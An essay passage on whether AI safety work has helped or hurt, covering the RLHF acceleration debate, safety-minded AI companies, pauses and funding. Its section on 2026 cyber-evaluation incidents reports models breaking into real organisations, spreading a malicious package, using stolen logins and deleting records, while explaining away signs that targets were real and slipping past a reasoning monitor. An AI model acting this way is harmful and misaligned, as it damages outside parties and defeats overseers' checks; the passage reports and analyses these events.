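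People who worry mainly about suffering also fear that alignment research that only partly succeeds could be worse than none. An AI with completely alien goals might have no use for conscious beings, whereas one with a distorted version of human goals might create vast numbers of them in terrible conditions. Defenders of this research can reply that hardly anyone wants such a future and that better methods make distortions rarer. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has data on how often almost-aligned AI would go wrong in this way.

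### Learning from human feedback

Some past safety work is old enough that we can compare its results with what people intended. The best-known dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he says he wanted to get a basic form of alignment working so that researchers could see how it failed and move on to harder problems. Critics think the work mainly made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer.

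Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days. In reply, Oliver Habryka estimated that ChatGPT brought it forward by 8 to 16 weeks. He thought ChatGPT's success led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and gave RLHF at least half the credit. The estimate to compare with Habryka's is Christiano's guess for the release of ChatGPT, which was one to four weeks, or about a fifth as long. Much of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF to succeed and how soon someone else would have developed it.

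Both sides looked for a comparison group. OpenAI had trained an earlier model to imitate highly rated answers and a later one with RLHF, and Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. But OpenAI may also have trained the two on different data. Microsoft then released a chatbot, apparently trained without RLHF, that behaved so badly that Habryka considered it commercially useless. Others blamed poor training data. Each comparison involves only two models, which differ in several ways, so neither settles the question.

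One reader argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work can't have done much good either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, as it does in most of science. This is right, but it makes the benefit depend on what researchers did with the extra time. Christiano admits that he expected the more advanced methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. Researchers could have worked on something else until larger models were available.

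Even if everyone agreed that RLHF brought AI forward by three weeks, they would still disagree about whether this was good or bad. Christiano thinks that holding back useful methods leads to more sudden progress later, and that alerting the public a little sooner may even help. Habryka fears that ChatGPT drew Google and Microsoft into a race that will be harder to regulate. This is complex cluelessness about a period of only a few years. We know that RLHF changed how companies build AI, but not whether that change made a catastrophe more or less likely.

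### Companies founded for the sake of safety

In the same discussion, Christiano said that a more convincing argument for harm was that people worried about safety had helped to train language models at all. This argument applies most strongly to companies. OpenAI's founders said they wanted advanced AI to benefit everyone, and in 2021 some of its staff left to start Anthropic because they wanted more emphasis on safety.

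On the favourable reading, a leading AI company can test safety methods on the most capable systems, publish its failures and push for rules that apply to its rivals. If it left the field, less careful companies would lead instead. On the unfavourable reading, it is one more strong competitor in a race that its founders considered dangerous. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace supports both readings, because a company has to build some of the most capable systems to have this kind of influence, and building them speeds up the race.

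Suppose that without the company, AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The extra competition adds one percentage point whoever builds the decisive system, but if the company builds it, its greater care takes off five. With a probability L that the company gets there first, the risk is

21% − 5L percentage points.

The company makes the world safer only if L is above 20%. If the competition adds two points instead of one, L has to be above 40%. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and comparing companies wouldn't reveal them. Habryka refused to count Anthropic's use of RLHF as evidence that others would have developed it, because many of the same people had worked at OpenAI. Safety-minded researchers have spread so widely through the industry that no unaffected part is left to use as a comparison group. We therefore don't know whether founding these companies has made the world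 safer or more dangerous, though it may be the largest effect that the AI safety movement has had.

### Tests that reached real companies

To learn how dangerous a model is before they release it, developers test whether it can break into computers. In 2026 some of these tests caused real break-ins. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a September assessment. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the set-up left them connected.

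In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public Python software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of its records. A third stopped after identifying its target as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the test.

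On a favourable reading, the tests revealed a serious fault while the models were still fairly limited and easy to stop. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for similar cases, gave METR access to investigate, and added automatic monitors that block such attempts. In a simulation Anthropic built of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30%. In a separate experiment, more alignment training reduced one of the faults behind the incidents, a tendency to explain away evidence that the target was real. This is good evidence that safety work can change how an AI system behaves, because the researchers controlled the training.

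Critics say the safety testing caused the harm it was supposed to prevent. On the day of the first disclosure, the software developer Simon Willison called such testing "a spectacularly risky business" (Willison, 2026). The results of the simulated version are also hard to apply elsewhere, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

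In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but in September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way. It had all the records and still took weeks to work out what had happened. Predicting how the incidents will affect AI in 2030 will be much harder.

The tests did a small amount of direct harm. They could make the arrival of more capable AI go better if companies respond by building safer systems or agreeing to slow down, or worse if better test scores make companies overconfident. Nobody knows yet which of these effects will matter more.

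### When a few projects do most of the harm

Effective altruists often argue that the best projects do hundreds or thousands of times as much good as ordinary ones, so it is worth looking for them. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, reply that the same arguments suggest that the worst projects do hundreds or thousands of times as much harm as ordinary failures. A project that can change how AI develops may well be able to change it for the worse.

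Suppose 98 of every 100 projects do one unit of good each, one does 1,000 units of good, and one does 1,000 units of harm. The average is about one unit of good. If the harmful project does 1,100 units of harm instead, the average is slightly below zero. A funder who looks at 50 random projects has a 36% chance of seeing neither of the extreme ones, in which case she would see only modest successes whether the average was positive or negative. A record of modest successes in AI safety is therefore weak evidence about the field's total effect.

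A funder should therefore spend much of her effort finding out how a project might go badly wrong, even if that seems unlikely. But this is no argument for doing nothing, since work that prevents a catastrophe would be among the extremely good outcomes.

### Plans that claim to need less foresight

Some plans for AI safety seem to require less foresight, because people can reverse them, adapt them or check their results soon. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause and governments to reach an international agreement, and Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown. A company can restart a paused project, while extinction is permanent. A pause also leaves the hardest judgements about the long run to people who may know more. It requires less foresight than choosing a particular future, but it can have irreversible effects too, since a rival that ignores it may take the lead and keep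 it. Supporters also have to predict that researchers would use the time well, and that whoever ended the pause would make a better decision than people can make now.

The people who run a training programme rely on a prediction about what its graduates will do, even though training researchers and founding institutes can look like a way to prepare for whatever happens. Researchers who worked on RLHF, for example, gained skills that were just as useful for commercial products. Suppose a programme trains 100 people, of whom 70 go into safety research and 30 help build more powerful AI. If the work of the 30 is harmful, the programme does harm overall when each of them does, on average, more than about 2.3 times as much harm as each safety researcher does good. Funders can't yet measure that ratio, though they can count the graduates.

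Near-term goals are much easier to check. A team can aim to cut the rate of harmful actions in a test from 80% to 30% and find out within months whether it has succeeded. But to conclude that the long-run future is better, the team has to make the same assumption as users of the surrogate index, that the early result captures everything that matters for the long-run outcome. This assumption could fail if a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, or if a company releases a more powerful model sooner because the scores look good. A donor can still support this work because preventing break-ins is good in itself. She then needs very little foresight, but she is no longer relying on the longtermist claim.

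More research would help with some of these predictions. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), language models predicted 3,068 effects from 39 economics papers with small errors, and their stated ranges contained the results about as often as the models predicted. Similar forecasts might help a funder judge which safety methods are likely to work in experiments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes AGI forecasting as immature and discusses intermediate milestones for testing forecasts before the final outcome is known. Neither approach can test a prediction about the distant future.

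Research also takes time, and there isn't much left if timelines are short. The next large set of questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament resolves in 2030. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, funders will have to make their most important grants before those questions resolve.
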